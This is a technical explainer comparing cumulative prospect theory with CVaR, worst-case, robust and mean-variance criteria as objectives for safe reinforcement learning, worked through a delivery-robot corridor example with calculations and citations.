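# Cumulative prospect theory versus CVaR and coherent risk measures as objectives for safe reinforcement learning

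## Returns, costs and what counts as safe in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers usually train the agent to maximize its total reward averaged over many attempts. That average can be high even if one attempt in a hundred ends in a wreck, so researchers have proposed other objectives that give bad outcomes more weight. One is based on cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a model from psychology that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It describes how people judge risky prospects, including their tendency to give rare events more weight than the odds warrant. Its main rivals come from finance and engineering and include conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

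It is unclear whether a model of human risk attitudes is a good objective for an agent that has to be safe, because an accurate model of how people weigh danger might give the agent either their caution or their mistakes.

### Decision processes, policies and episodes

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions might be the directions it can drive in, and the probabilities would cover events such as finding a door locked.

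A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to each available action. One run of the policy, from a starting state until the task ends or the time runs out, is an episode. The return is the total reward of one episode,

$$R = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. Work on safety often keeps a separate total for harm. The cost of an episode, $C = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{H-1}$, might count collisions, or the steps on which a robot went too fast. Where a problem has only one total, a cost is just a negative return.

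The same policy in the same environment can produce different returns on different runs. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) lists three sources of this randomness: the policy's choice of actions, the environment's transitions between states, and the rewards may each be random. A policy therefore has a probability distribution of returns, called the return distribution, and the expected return is the mean of that distribution.

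A quantile is another such number. The 90% quantile of cost is the smallest value that at least 90% of episodes do not exceed. Banks call a quantile of their losses value-at-risk. It is easy to explain, but it carries no information about how large the costs beyond it are. If 90 episodes in 100 cost nothing, the 90% quantile is 0 whether the other ten cost 100 each or a million each.

### Equal averages, unequal disasters

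Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the same figures, 90 episodes at cost 0 and ten at cost 100, to show what an average leaves out. The mean cost is 10, the same as for a second policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode. Training on average cost gives the agent no reason to prefer either policy, even though the first does serious damage in a tenth of its episodes and the second never does.

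A fair objection is that, if a cost of 100 stands for a robot at the bottom of a staircase and a cost of 10 for scuffed paint, the designer may simply have set the cost of a fall too low. Raising it to 1,000 would separate the two policies by their average cost, without a new theory of risk. This works well when the disaster is a single recognisable event. It works less well when harm builds up over an episode, because no individual step deserves an extreme cost. The designer then has to specify how much worse one episode with a total cost of 100 is than ten episodes with a total of 10 each, and every criterion in the dispute over CPT is partly a way of doing that.

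Safety can also require giving up very little expected return. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a small example by Matthias Heger with two policies. If we ignore a small later reward that both policies collect, one has an expected return of 311 and a worst possible return of 44, while the other always earns 310. An agent that maximises expected return picks the first policy, which raises its expected return by 1 point but lowers its worst possible return by 266.

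Trained agents show the same gap, although the evidence needs careful reading. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that try to keep average cost within a budget, using three simulated navigation tasks and a budget of 25 per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes. Across the nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on mean cost, so most of these results show that training missed its target, rather than that a policy can meet an average budget and still have very high-cost episodes.

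A policy with an acceptable average cost can still have very high costs in its worst episodes. The constrained policy optimisation algorithm had a mean cost of 19 on one task, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On another task, Tetteh and Fleming's own method had a mean of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204, even though it already penalises the predicted bad tail. Most of these results rest on three training runs each, so the exact ratios may well change. The overall pattern is hard to doubt, because a limit on average cost does not keep the worst episodes near that limit.

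### The corridor choice

We can compare criteria by hand on a small example, which we call the corridor choice. A delivery robot reaches a blocked corridor and can either take a detour, which always costs 45, or push through, which costs 100 or 0 with equal probability.

Pushing through has an average cost of 50, which is 5 more than the detour, and it is the only option that can end badly. The detour is therefore the better choice both on average and as a matter of ordinary caution. A robot that pushes through accepts 5 more units of average cost for a chance of incurring no cost at all. Economists call this risk seeking, which is a strange property for a safety objective.

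We can compare criteria that produce numbers on different scales by converting each one into a certainty equivalent, which is the sure cost that the criterion ranks equal to a given gamble. For an agent that minimises average cost, the certainty equivalent of pushing through is the average itself, 50. For an agent that minimises the worst possible cost, it is 100. The robot pushes through only if the certainty equivalent is below 45, the cost of the detour. A certainty equivalent above the average cost means that the criterion is risk averse in that gamble, and one below the average means that it is risk seeking.

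In this example, the quantile criterion is very sensitive to the chosen level. Half of the push-through episodes have zero cost, so the 50% quantile is 0, and a robot that minimises its median cost pushes through the blockage. At the 51% quantile, the certainty equivalent jumps to 100 and the robot takes the detour. Even a criterion that sounds cautious can be this sensitive to one parameter, which is a good reason to test candidate criteria on numerical examples before trusting their descriptions.

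### Objective or constraint

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters to ensure "reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. The definition is loose, probably because it had to cover many kinds of work, and it leaves open where a measure of risk should enter the problem.

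Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, set out two arrangements. Write $G$ for any measure of risk. With risk as the objective, the agent minimises $G$ and nothing else. With risk as a constraint, the agent pursues an ordinary average and must keep $G$ under a ceiling. In terms of returns and costs, that is

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(C) \le \beta.$$

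In their example, a commuter driving to work might minimise average travel time while requiring that the trip take less than an hour on at least 99% of days. They mention a colleague who avoids the highway altogether, partly for fear of the rare enormous delay.

The arrangement matters as much as the choice of $G$. Suppose the corridor robot also earns a reward of 10 for a prompt delivery through the corridor and 6 for a late one by the detour, and suppose $G$ is the worst possible cost. With a ceiling of 60, the robot can't push through, so it takes the detour. With a ceiling of 100, both routes qualify and the robot pushes through for the higher reward, even though the worst case is 100 there and only 45 on the detour. With a ceiling of 40, neither route qualifies and the problem has no solution, which shows the designer that no available route meets the limit. A pure objective gives no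 such warning, because it always yields some best action, even when every action is terrible.

If designers fold harm into the return and use a single objective, a large enough reward within an episode cancels the harm done in that episode. A ceiling on a separate cost total prevents this. In a delivery task, for example, extra deliveries cannot offset collisions above the ceiling. The ceiling is also expressed in units of harm, so safety engineers can debate what it should be. Prashanth and Fu similarly note that a limit on variance may mean more to a practitioner than the risk parameter of an exponential objective.

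A robot that never leaves its dock can satisfy a safety constraint while accomplishing nothing, which is why Tetteh and Fleming insist on reporting return beside tail cost. In practice, many algorithms replace the hard ceiling on risk with a penalty equal to a multiplier $\lambda$ times the overshoot, and they raise $\lambda$ while the estimated risk is too high. With neural networks, this procedure does not guarantee that the final policy respects the ceiling.

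The distinction between objective and constraint matters for CPT because the literature tends to place CPT and CVaR differently. Prashanth and Fu develop CPT as an objective and CVaR as a constraint, though their treatment of coherent risk measures, a class that includes CVaR, also covers the objective. Comparing a CPT objective with a CVaR constraint changes both the risk measure and its position in the problem, so an advantage due to one may be credited to the other. Neither position is required. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) allows a family of measures that includes CVaR in the objective, the constraints, or both.

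CPT also differs in purpose. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, present it as a descriptive model of human choice and say they aim to align an agent's behaviour with preferences that someone has already measured or specified. That goal is sensible for a treatment plan that should suit a particular patient, for example, but meeting it does not ensure that the agent's behaviour is safe for other people.

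### Chance in the environment and error in the model

The corridor choice treated the 50% as known, but real designers have to estimate such numbers and can get them wrong. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the environment is perfectly known, such as the outcome of a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the environment itself, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

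Whether randomness or missing information contributes more uncertainty depends on the application. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) argues that driving is nearly deterministic and that most of the uncertainty there comes from missing information. The two also differ in their effects over time. If a robot faces the same corridor a thousand times, good and bad luck will roughly even out, but a wrong estimate of the odds will do the same damage on every trip.

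The best-known way to handle uncertainty about the environment is the robust Markov decision process. The designer specifies a set of plausible environments and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across them. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one case of a general scheme that averages the return over the randomness within each plausible environment, then applies a risk measure to how that average varies across environments.

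A robust objective can still accept a large chance of a bad outcome, because its inner step is an average. Suppose testing has established only that the chance of cost 100 in the corridor lies between 30% and 44%. In the least favourable case, pushing through costs 44 on average, which is less than 45, so the robust robot pushes through. It is fully guarded against model error within that range, but it accepts up to a 44% chance of the bad outcome.

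Protection also fails if the model of the corridor omits the bad outcome because nobody thought of it. Pushing through then appears to have a sure cost of 0, so its average, CVaR and worst case are all 0. CPT gives the omitted outcome no weight either, even though it emphasizes rare events, because the weighting functions that Lepel and Barakat define assign a weight of zero to an event of probability zero.

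## How cumulative prospect theory values a policy

For several decades, economists used expected utility theory both to describe how people choose and to prescribe how they should. In that theory, a person assigns each final outcome a number, its utility, and prefers the gamble with the highest average utility. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people assign value to gains and losses instead of final wealth, and that decision weights replace probabilities.

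Expected utility theory could not explain several patterns that experiments repeatedly found in people's choices. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% matters more to people than raising it from 10% to 11%. Describing an outcome as a loss instead of a gain can change their choice, and many people would rather risk a larger loss than accept a sure one. Prospect theory was developed to explain such patterns, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, extended it to gambles with any number of outcomes. They call it "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", meaning that it predicts what people will do, whether or not they are wise to do it. A designer who trains an agent to maximise a CPT value uses the theory to prescribe what the agent should do.

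### Why the weights became cumulative

The 1979 version of prospect theory transformed the probability of each outcome separately, so it sometimes ranked a plainly worse gamble higher. This violated stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble should rank above another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of return and more likely to reach some.

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) uses an example from Fennema and Wakker, a lottery with 20 equally likely outcomes that run from −10 to 180 in steps of 10. Suppose each outcome's 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, which is close to what the 1992 data imply for gains, and each outcome counts at face value. The outcomes add up to 1,700, so the lottery has a value of 0.13 × 1,700 = 221, while a sure 180 has a value of 180. A theory that weights each probability separately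 in this way would therefore rank the lottery above its best prize.

The original theory avoided this result by assuming that people discard obviously dominated options before evaluating the rest. A learning algorithm has no such step and searches for whatever policy scores highest, so it would tend to exploit a flaw of this kind.

The cumulative version removes the flaw by transforming the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, or at least as badly. The economist John Quiggin had proposed the method in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman applied it to gains and losses separately. Unlike the original, the cumulative version cannot explain why people sometimes choose a dominated gamble when the dominance is hard to see. That hardly matters for a training objective, because the agent isn't meant to copy this mistake.

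### The value of a gain or a loss

A CPT calculation starts from a reference point $x_0$, the return that counts as neutral. The value function then converts each gain or loss $y = R - x_0$ into a number:

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} y^{a} & \text{if } y \ge 0 \\ -k\,(-y)^{a} & \text{if } y < 0 \end{cases}$$

The standard parameters are $a = 0.88$ and $k = 2.25$. Because the exponent $a$ is below 1, each further unit counts less than the one before, which Tversky and Kahneman call diminishing sensitivity. With the reference point at zero cost, the first 10 units of cost lower the value by 17.1, but an increase from 90 to 100 lowers it by only 11.5.

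The multiplier $k$ represents loss aversion. A loss of 10 lowers the value 2.25 times as much as a gain of 10 raises it. In the 1992 experiment, the median student wanted a prize of $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100.

### From probabilities to decision weights

CPT uses one weighting function for gains, $w^+$, and another for losses, $w^-$. Both rise from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1. Tversky and Kahneman gave them the form

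$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\eta}}{\left(p^{\eta} + (1-p)^{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta}},$$

with $\eta = 0.61$ for gains and $\eta = 0.69$ for losses. These values produce inverse-S weighting, a curve that overweights rare extreme outcomes and underweights moderate and high probabilities. A 50% chance gets a weight of 0.421 if it leads to a gain and 0.454 if it leads to a loss. A common alternative, due to Drazen Prelec, is $w(p) = \exp(-(-\ln p)^{\eta})$. With $\eta = 0.65$ it gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.455, almost the same as the Tversky-Kahneman curve for losses.

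To get the weight of a single outcome, list the possible returns from worst to best, $x_1 < \dots < x_K$, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The decision weights are

$$\pi_i = \begin{cases} w^-(p_1 + \dots + p_i) - w^-(p_1 + \dots + p_{i-1}) & \text{if } x_i < x_0 \\ w^+(p_i + \dots + p_K) - w^+(p_{i+1} + \dots + p_K) & \text{if } x_i \ge x_0 \end{cases}$$

and the CPT value is $\sum_i \pi_i\, v(x_i - x_0)$. The weight of a loss is therefore the extra weight that comes from widening "worse than this" to "this bad or worse". For gains, the same calculation runs down from the best outcome.

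Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the formula with a die roll. The player receives the number rolled in dollars if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd. With the standard parameters, the calculation is as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.167 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |
| −3 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −1 | 0.167 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
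| 2 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |

All six outcomes are equally likely, but the best and the worst get more than twice the weight of the mildest ones. The weights add up to 0.875 because separate functions weight gains and losses, and the combined weights need not total 1. The game pays 50 cents on average, yet its CPT value is −1.44, the same as that of a sure loss of about 60 cents. The player refuses the game because of loss aversion. Without loss aversion ($k = 1$), the CPT value would be +0.27 and the player would accept.

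For a return with any distribution, Lepel and Barakat write the CPT value as an integral:

$$\mathrm{CPT}(R) = \int_0^\infty w^+\big(P(v^+ > z)\big)\,dz - \int_0^\infty w^-\big(P(v^- > z)\big)\,dz$$

Here $v^+$ is the value of a gain and $v^-$ is the magnitude of a loss's value, and each is 0 otherwise. The mean of a nonnegative quantity equals the integral over $z \ge 0$ of the probability that it exceeds $z$. The formula computes two such integrals, one for gains and one for losses, after applying a weighting function to every probability.

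### The corridor choice under CPT

The delivery robot can take a detour that costs 45 or push through for a cost of 100 or 0 with equal probability. Put the reference point at zero cost, so that every positive cost is a loss. The detour is certain and has a weight of 1, which gives

$$v(-45) = -2.25 \times 45^{0.88} = -64.1.$$

For pushing through, the zero-cost outcome contributes nothing, and the other contributes

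$$w^-(0.5)\, v(-100) = 0.454 \times (-129.5) = -58.8.$$

The second number is higher, so the robot pushes through. The certainty equivalent of pushing through is about 40.8, the sure cost whose value is also −58.8. That is below the average cost of 50, so the criterion is risk seeking in this gamble.

This matches what people do. Tversky and Kahneman offered their students almost the same gamble, a 50% chance of losing $100, and the median student considered it as bad as a sure loss of $42, so that student, too, would rather gamble than pay $45.

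Changing one element of the calculation at a time shows which of them matter.

| Version of the criterion | Certainty equivalent of pushing through | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard parameters, reference at zero cost | 40.8 | Push through |
| No probability weighting | 45.5 | Detour |
| No curvature in the value function | 45.4 | Detour |
| Loss aversion raised from 2.25 to 10 | 40.8 | Push through |
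| Reference at a cost of 45 | 58.9 | Detour |

Curvature or probability weighting alone lowers the certainty equivalent from 50 to about 45.5, which is not quite enough to change the robot's choice, but the two together do change it. Loss aversion has no effect when every outcome is a loss or neutral, because it multiplies the values of both options by the same factor. Raising it would therefore not make the robot more careful in this corridor.

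Loss aversion starts to matter when the reference point moves to a cost of 45, which is the cost of the detour. Pushing through is then a mixed gamble, with a gain of 45 or a loss of 55, and its CPT value is −22.7, compared with 0 for the detour. Only the reference point has changed, and the costs and probabilities are the same as before.

Multiplying all the costs by the same number doesn't change the robot's choice either, provided the reference stays at zero cost. Tversky and Kahneman point out that, with a power value function, this multiplies the certainty equivalent by that number. The robot would still push through if the two costs were 45 million and 100 million.

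### From gambles to whole episodes

Every policy has a return distribution, so it also has a CPT value. Prashanth and colleagues apply the formula once, to the return of the whole episode, so their objective is static. Lin (2013) had earlier proposed a nested objective, which applies CPT again at every step. The static form has no Bellman equation, the recursion that lets standard algorithms compute a state's value from the values of the states that may follow it.

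Prashanth and colleagues describe "human-centered" problems, in which an agent controls a system on people's behalf and should produce the outcomes those people prefer. They were not trying to make agents safe. Their running example is traffic lights. If drivers judge delays as CPT describes, a controller meant to satisfy them should maximise the CPT value of the delay.

Prashanth and colleagues come closest to a safety argument in a remark about errors in the model. Suppose stock A gains $10,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, while stock B gains $11 for certain. An investor who maximises the average gain buys B. If the true probability is 0.002, A is the better buy, so a tiny error in the estimate reverses the decision. They suggest that CPT can account for such errors because it inflates low probabilities. With the standard parameters, a CPT investor chooses A, the long shot,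 under both estimates. Inflating the probability of a rare gain makes an agent take more risk, so it protects against model error only when the rare event is a bad one.

Prashanth and colleagues also point out that CPT's general formula can reproduce other criteria, including CVaR. The formula gives CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes if every outcome counts as a loss at face value and $w^-(p) = \min(p/0.05,\, 1)$ replaces the inverse-S curve. This does not make the curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to human choices any safer, because obtaining CVaR requires replacing them.

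### Who sets the reference point and the parameters

The reference point must be fixed before an agent can train, but CPT gives no rule for choosing it. Tversky and Kahneman assume that people frame a problem before evaluating it, but concede that no formal theory of framing exists. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, list the status quo, an expected outcome and a normal operating level as possible reference points, and note that the choice varies with the person and the situation. In their traffic simulation, Prashanth and colleagues used each route's delays under fixed-timing lights as the reference point, so a shorter delay under the learned controller counted as a gain for the driver.

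Lepel and Barakat expect the value and weighting functions to come from domain experts, surveys or earlier studies of the people concerned, and leave learning them from data to future work. The easiest option is to use the 1992 parameter estimates, as Prashanth and colleagues did.

Those numbers are medians from only 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The students received a flat $25, so none of them stood to lose anything, and the largest loss in the main set of gambles was $400. Tversky and Kahneman argue that real money makes little difference, citing an experiment in Beijing in which students could win about three times their monthly income and still overvalued small chances of winning. But that experiment concerned gains, so it offers little support for using the same curves on crashes or injuries.

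The medians summarize even the experiment's own data imperfectly. With the standard parameters, CPT predicts that a person would demand a possible gain of about $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the median student asked for $202. Individual students were also inconsistent. When they saw the same gambles again in another session, the correlation between their two sets of answers averaged only 0.55, so fitting CPT to one person would take many questions.

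Vaidanis and Kountouris offer a more concrete way to express these preferences. Take an agent at position $x$ that can stay put or accept a bet, with a possible loss of $d_1$ and a possible gain of $d_2$. Leaving probability weighting aside, the agent should accept only if the chance of winning is above

$$p^* = \frac{v(x) - v(x - d_1)}{v(x + d_2) - v(x - d_1)},$$

where $v$ gives the value of each position relative to the reference point. For equal stakes at the reference point, the standard value function gives $p^* = 2.25/3.25$, or 69%. Engineers can probably discuss whether an agent should require a 69% chance of success more easily than whether its loss aversion should be 2.25. The full set of CPT parameters raises the requirement to about 79%. Vaidanis and Kountouris keep the two effects apart, so that a designer can see how much of the caution comes from the value function and how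 much from the distortion of probabilities.

They apply the same separation to the weighting curve. In Prelec's function, $w(p) = \exp(-c\,(-\ln p)^{\eta})$, a second parameter $c$ raises or lowers the whole curve, while $\eta$ controls its bend. In the corridor, with $\eta = 0.65$, lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.8 raises the certainty equivalent of pushing through from 40.8 to 48.9, and the robot takes the detour.

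Their analysis also shows how easily loss aversion can disappear at high stakes. An even bet offers equal chances of winning or losing the same amount. The power function guarantees that an agent refuses all such bets only under certain restrictions, such as equal exponents for gains and losses with a loss multiplier above 1. If a designer fits the exponents separately and gets 0.9 for gains and 0.8 for losses, with the multiplier still at 2.25 and no probability weighting, the agent refuses even bets below roughly 3,300 units but accepts larger ones.

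An exponential value function, proposed by Köbberling and Wakker, avoids another defect of the power function, whose slope is infinite at the reference point. But it flattens out for large losses. With a curvature of 0.05 on both sides, the usual multiplier of 2.25 and again no probability weighting, the agent requires a 96% chance of winning to risk a loss of 1 for a gain of 0.1, which is stricter than the break-even chance of 91%. It requires only an 85% chance to risk a loss of 100 for a gain of 10, although the break-even chance is the same. Vaidanis and Kountouris prove that for any value function with the usual S shape and finite slopes at the reference point, there are bets with a large possible loss and a small possible gain for which the required chance of winning falls as the stakes begin to grow.

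## CVaR, the worst case and mean-variance

With the standard CPT parameters, the delivery robot pushes through the blocked corridor, because it treats a 50% chance of a cost of 100 the same as a sure cost of 40.8. CVaR, the worst case and mean-variance all send it on the detour, but for different reasons, and those differences matter more in more complex problems.

### The average of the worst episodes

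CVaR at tail fraction $\alpha$ is the average cost over the worst $\alpha$ share of episodes. With 100 recorded episodes, the estimate at 5% is the average of the five highest costs. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR equals the mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, it approaches the highest possible cost. Some papers label CVaR by its confidence level instead, so "CVaR at 95%" and "CVaR at 5%" can refer to the same quantity.

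In the corridor, the worst 5% of push-through episodes all have a cost of 100, so the CVaR is 100. It stays at 100 for every tail fraction $\alpha$ up to 50%. Beyond that, the tail includes episodes with no cost, and the CVaR falls to $50/\alpha$, which is 62.5 at 80%. It never drops below 50, so the robot takes the detour at every tail fraction. Under the quantile criterion, the robot's choice changed between the 50% and 51% levels.

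Prashanth and Fu, like many others, define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the quantile. This is correct for continuous distributions but can be badly wrong for discrete ones. For the policy with 90 episodes at cost 0 and ten at cost 100, and a tail fraction of 20%, the 80% quantile is 0. Every episode costs at least 0, so this definition averages all hundred episodes and gives 10. But the worst twenty episodes are ten at 100 and ten at 0, which average 50. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* says the correct definition "splits the atom", because it counts only as much of the probability at the quantile as is needed to fill the tail.

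CVaR also has a second formula, which most algorithms rely on:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C - t)^+\big] \right\}$$

Here $(C-t)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $t$, or 0 if it does not. Suppose the robot's operator sets aside a reserve $t$ before each episode and pays $1/\alpha$ for every unit of cost beyond it. At a tail fraction of 5%, each unit of overrun costs 20. Raising the reserve by one unit costs 1 in every episode and saves $1/\alpha$ in each episode that overruns, for an average saving of $P(C > t)/\alpha$. This lowers the operator's average total as long as more than a share $\alpha$ of episodes cost more than $t$, so the best reserve is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of cost, or value-at-risk.

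For the corridor at a tail fraction of 80%, a reserve of 0 gives a total of 62.5, a reserve of 20 gives 70, and a reserve of −10 gives 65. The minimum is at 0, the 20% quantile. At a tail fraction of exactly 50%, every reserve between 0 and 100 gives the same total of 100, because each one separates the lower-loss half of the episodes from the higher-loss half.

The formula is useful because only an ordinary average remains once $t$ is fixed. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) used it to minimise a portfolio's CVaR and find its value-at-risk in a single calculation. A learning algorithm can likewise adjust the policy and $t$ together.

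CVaR is also a limited kind of worst case. Ni (2025) states in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures* that CVaR equals the highest average cost an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. At 80%, the opponent can raise the chance of a bad push-through from 50% to 62.5%, which again gives a CVaR of 62.5. At 5%, the opponent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to at most 2%. CVaR therefore limits the influence of a rare event, while the worst-case criterion does not.

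### Two meanings of the worst case

The phrase "worst case" can refer to the worst outcome that chance may produce or to the worst model of the environment:

$$\max_{\omega:\,P(\omega)>0} C(\omega) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_P[C]$$

In the first expression, $\omega$ ranges over every possible course of an episode. The second expression is the criterion of the robust Markov decision process, where the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the plausible models.

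Pushing through has a worst outcome of 100, so a robot that minimises the worst outcome takes the detour. The robust value of pushing through depends on the set of probabilities the designer allows for the bad outcome. If the designer is sure that the probability is 50%, the set has a single member and the robust value is the mean, 50. If the probability could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the robust value is 60. The robot takes the detour in either case. If the designer allows every probability from 0 to 1, the two meanings of "worst case" give the same value, 100.

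Minimising the worst outcome ignores probabilities, except for whether they are zero. Suppose pushing through has a one-in-a-million chance of costing 46 and otherwise costs nothing. The average cost is 0.000046 and the CVaR at 5% is 0.00092. The worst outcome is 46, so the robot always takes the detour, at a cost of 45. If someone then adds to the model a one-in-a-billion chance that a ceiling falls on the detour, at a cost of 200, the robot switches to the corridor. If a building fire could cost 1,000 on either route, both routes have the same worst outcome and the criterion no longer distinguishes between them. The policy therefore depends mainly on which remote possibilities the modeller happened to include.

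A robust criterion has a similar weakness, because an uncertainty set doesn't include probabilities for its members. Suppose the designer can't quite rule out a model in which the corridor floor has given way and pushing through always costs 1,000. Once that model is in the set, the robust robot avoids the corridor, however implausible the model is. Robustness works well with a tight range derived from data, but poorly if the set includes every model the designer can't rule out.

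### Mean-variance and the refused lottery ticket

The mean-variance approach goes back to Harry Markowitz's work on choosing investments. It rewards a high average return and penalises variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \theta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

With costs, a mean-variance agent minimises $\mathbb{E}[C] + \theta\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$. Pushing through the corridor has a mean cost of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so with $\theta = 0.05$ its value is 50 + 125 = 175. The detour always costs 45, so its value is 45 and the robot takes it. But 175 is an odd certainty equivalent for pushing through, because no push-through episode can cost more than 100.

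This oddity becomes a defect when some of the variance comes from high returns. Compare a sure return of 0 with a gamble that returns 100 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The gamble can't do worse than the sure return. Its mean is 10 and its variance is 900, so its score is 10 − 0.05 × 900 = −35. The agent therefore rejects the gamble, and would even accept a sure loss of 30 to avoid it.

A bigger prize makes this worse. With the same 10% chance of winning, the objective is 0.55 for a prize of 10, 0.2 for a prize of 20 and −1.05 for a prize of 30. The squared term grows faster than the mean, so the agent would refuse an uncertain improvement to any plan if the improvement were large enough. A ceiling on variance has the same effect, since any ceiling below 900 rules out the ticket. Penalising the standard deviation instead removes the problem of scale, but the objective can still violate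 dominance. With a penalty of half the standard deviation, the ticket is worth 10 − 15 = −5.

Variance also does not distinguish a tail of high costs from a tail of low costs. Suppose one policy has a cost of 45 in 90% of episodes and 95 in the rest, while another has a cost of 55 in 90% of episodes and 5 in the rest. Both have a mean of 50 and a variance of 225, but the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes is 95 under the first policy and 55 under the second.

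Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for General Loss Distributions*, point out that minimising CVaR, value-at-risk or variance is equivalent when losses are normally distributed. A normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and variance, so at a given mean the three criteria rank policies identically. Safety work mostly concerns costs that are usually zero and occasionally enormous, which are far from normally distributed.

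The certainty equivalents of pushing through show how far apart the criteria are.

| Criterion | Certainty equivalent of pushing through | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| CPT, standard parameters, reference at zero cost | 40.8 | Push through |
| Average cost | 50 | Detour |
| CVaR at 80% | 62.5 | Detour |
| CVaR at 5% | 100 | Detour |
| Worst outcome | 100 | Detour |
| Mean plus 0.05 × variance | 175 | Detour |

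### Distortion and spectral measures

CVaR belongs to a larger family that overlaps with CPT. For a nonnegative cost, a distortion risk measure passes each probability $P(C > z)$ through a function $g$ that rises from 0 to 1, and then integrates:

$$\rho_g(C) = \int_0^\infty g\big(P(C > z)\big)\,dz$$

Setting $g(p) = p$ gives the mean, and setting $g(p) = \min(p/\alpha, 1)$ gives CVaR. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $p = \alpha$ gives the $1-\alpha$ quantile, and one that jumps to 1 as soon as $p$ is above 0 gives the worst outcome. In the corridor, the certainty equivalent of pushing through is $100\,g(0.5)$.

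The shape of $g$ determines whether the measure is coherent, meaning that it satisfies four consistency axioms from finance. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) explains that a concave $g$ gives a coherent measure. The slope of a concave $g$ never increases as $p$ grows, so a slice of probability at the bad end of the distribution gets at least as much weight as an equal slice of milder outcomes. CVaR has a concave $g$, but the quantile does not. The inverse-S curve is not concave either, because it gets steeper again near $p = 1$.

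A spectral risk measure is a distortion measure whose $g$ is concave and has no jump at 0. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses the equivalent form

$$\rho_\phi(C) = \int_0^1 Q_C(q)\,\phi(q)\,dq,$$

where $Q_C(q)$ is the $q$-quantile of cost and the spectrum $\phi$ is a set of weights that never decrease as costs get worse and that integrate to 1. The spectrum of CVaR at 5% is 20 over the worst 5% of episodes and 0 everywhere else. It therefore can't distinguish a policy that costs 100 in 5% of episodes and nothing otherwise from one that costs 100 in 5% of episodes and 99 otherwise. An equal mixture of the mean and the CVaR is also spectral, and it gives the first policy 52.5 and the second 99.5.

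*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses a smoother weighting. The middle setting of its power spectrum is $\phi(q) = 2q$, so the weight rises steadily from the best episode to the worst. With these weights, pushing through the corridor has a certainty equivalent of 75.

### Whether CPT generalises coherent risk measures

Prashanth and colleagues describe CPT as "more general than the classic expected utility and coherent risk measures", although the only risk measures they name as special cases are the mean, value-at-risk and CVaR. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) also presents CPT as a generalisation of other risk metrics, but notes that the CPT value is not coherent. These two statements are compatible because a broad family can have both coherent and incoherent members. But the claim that CPT generalises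 coherent risk measures as a whole is too strong.

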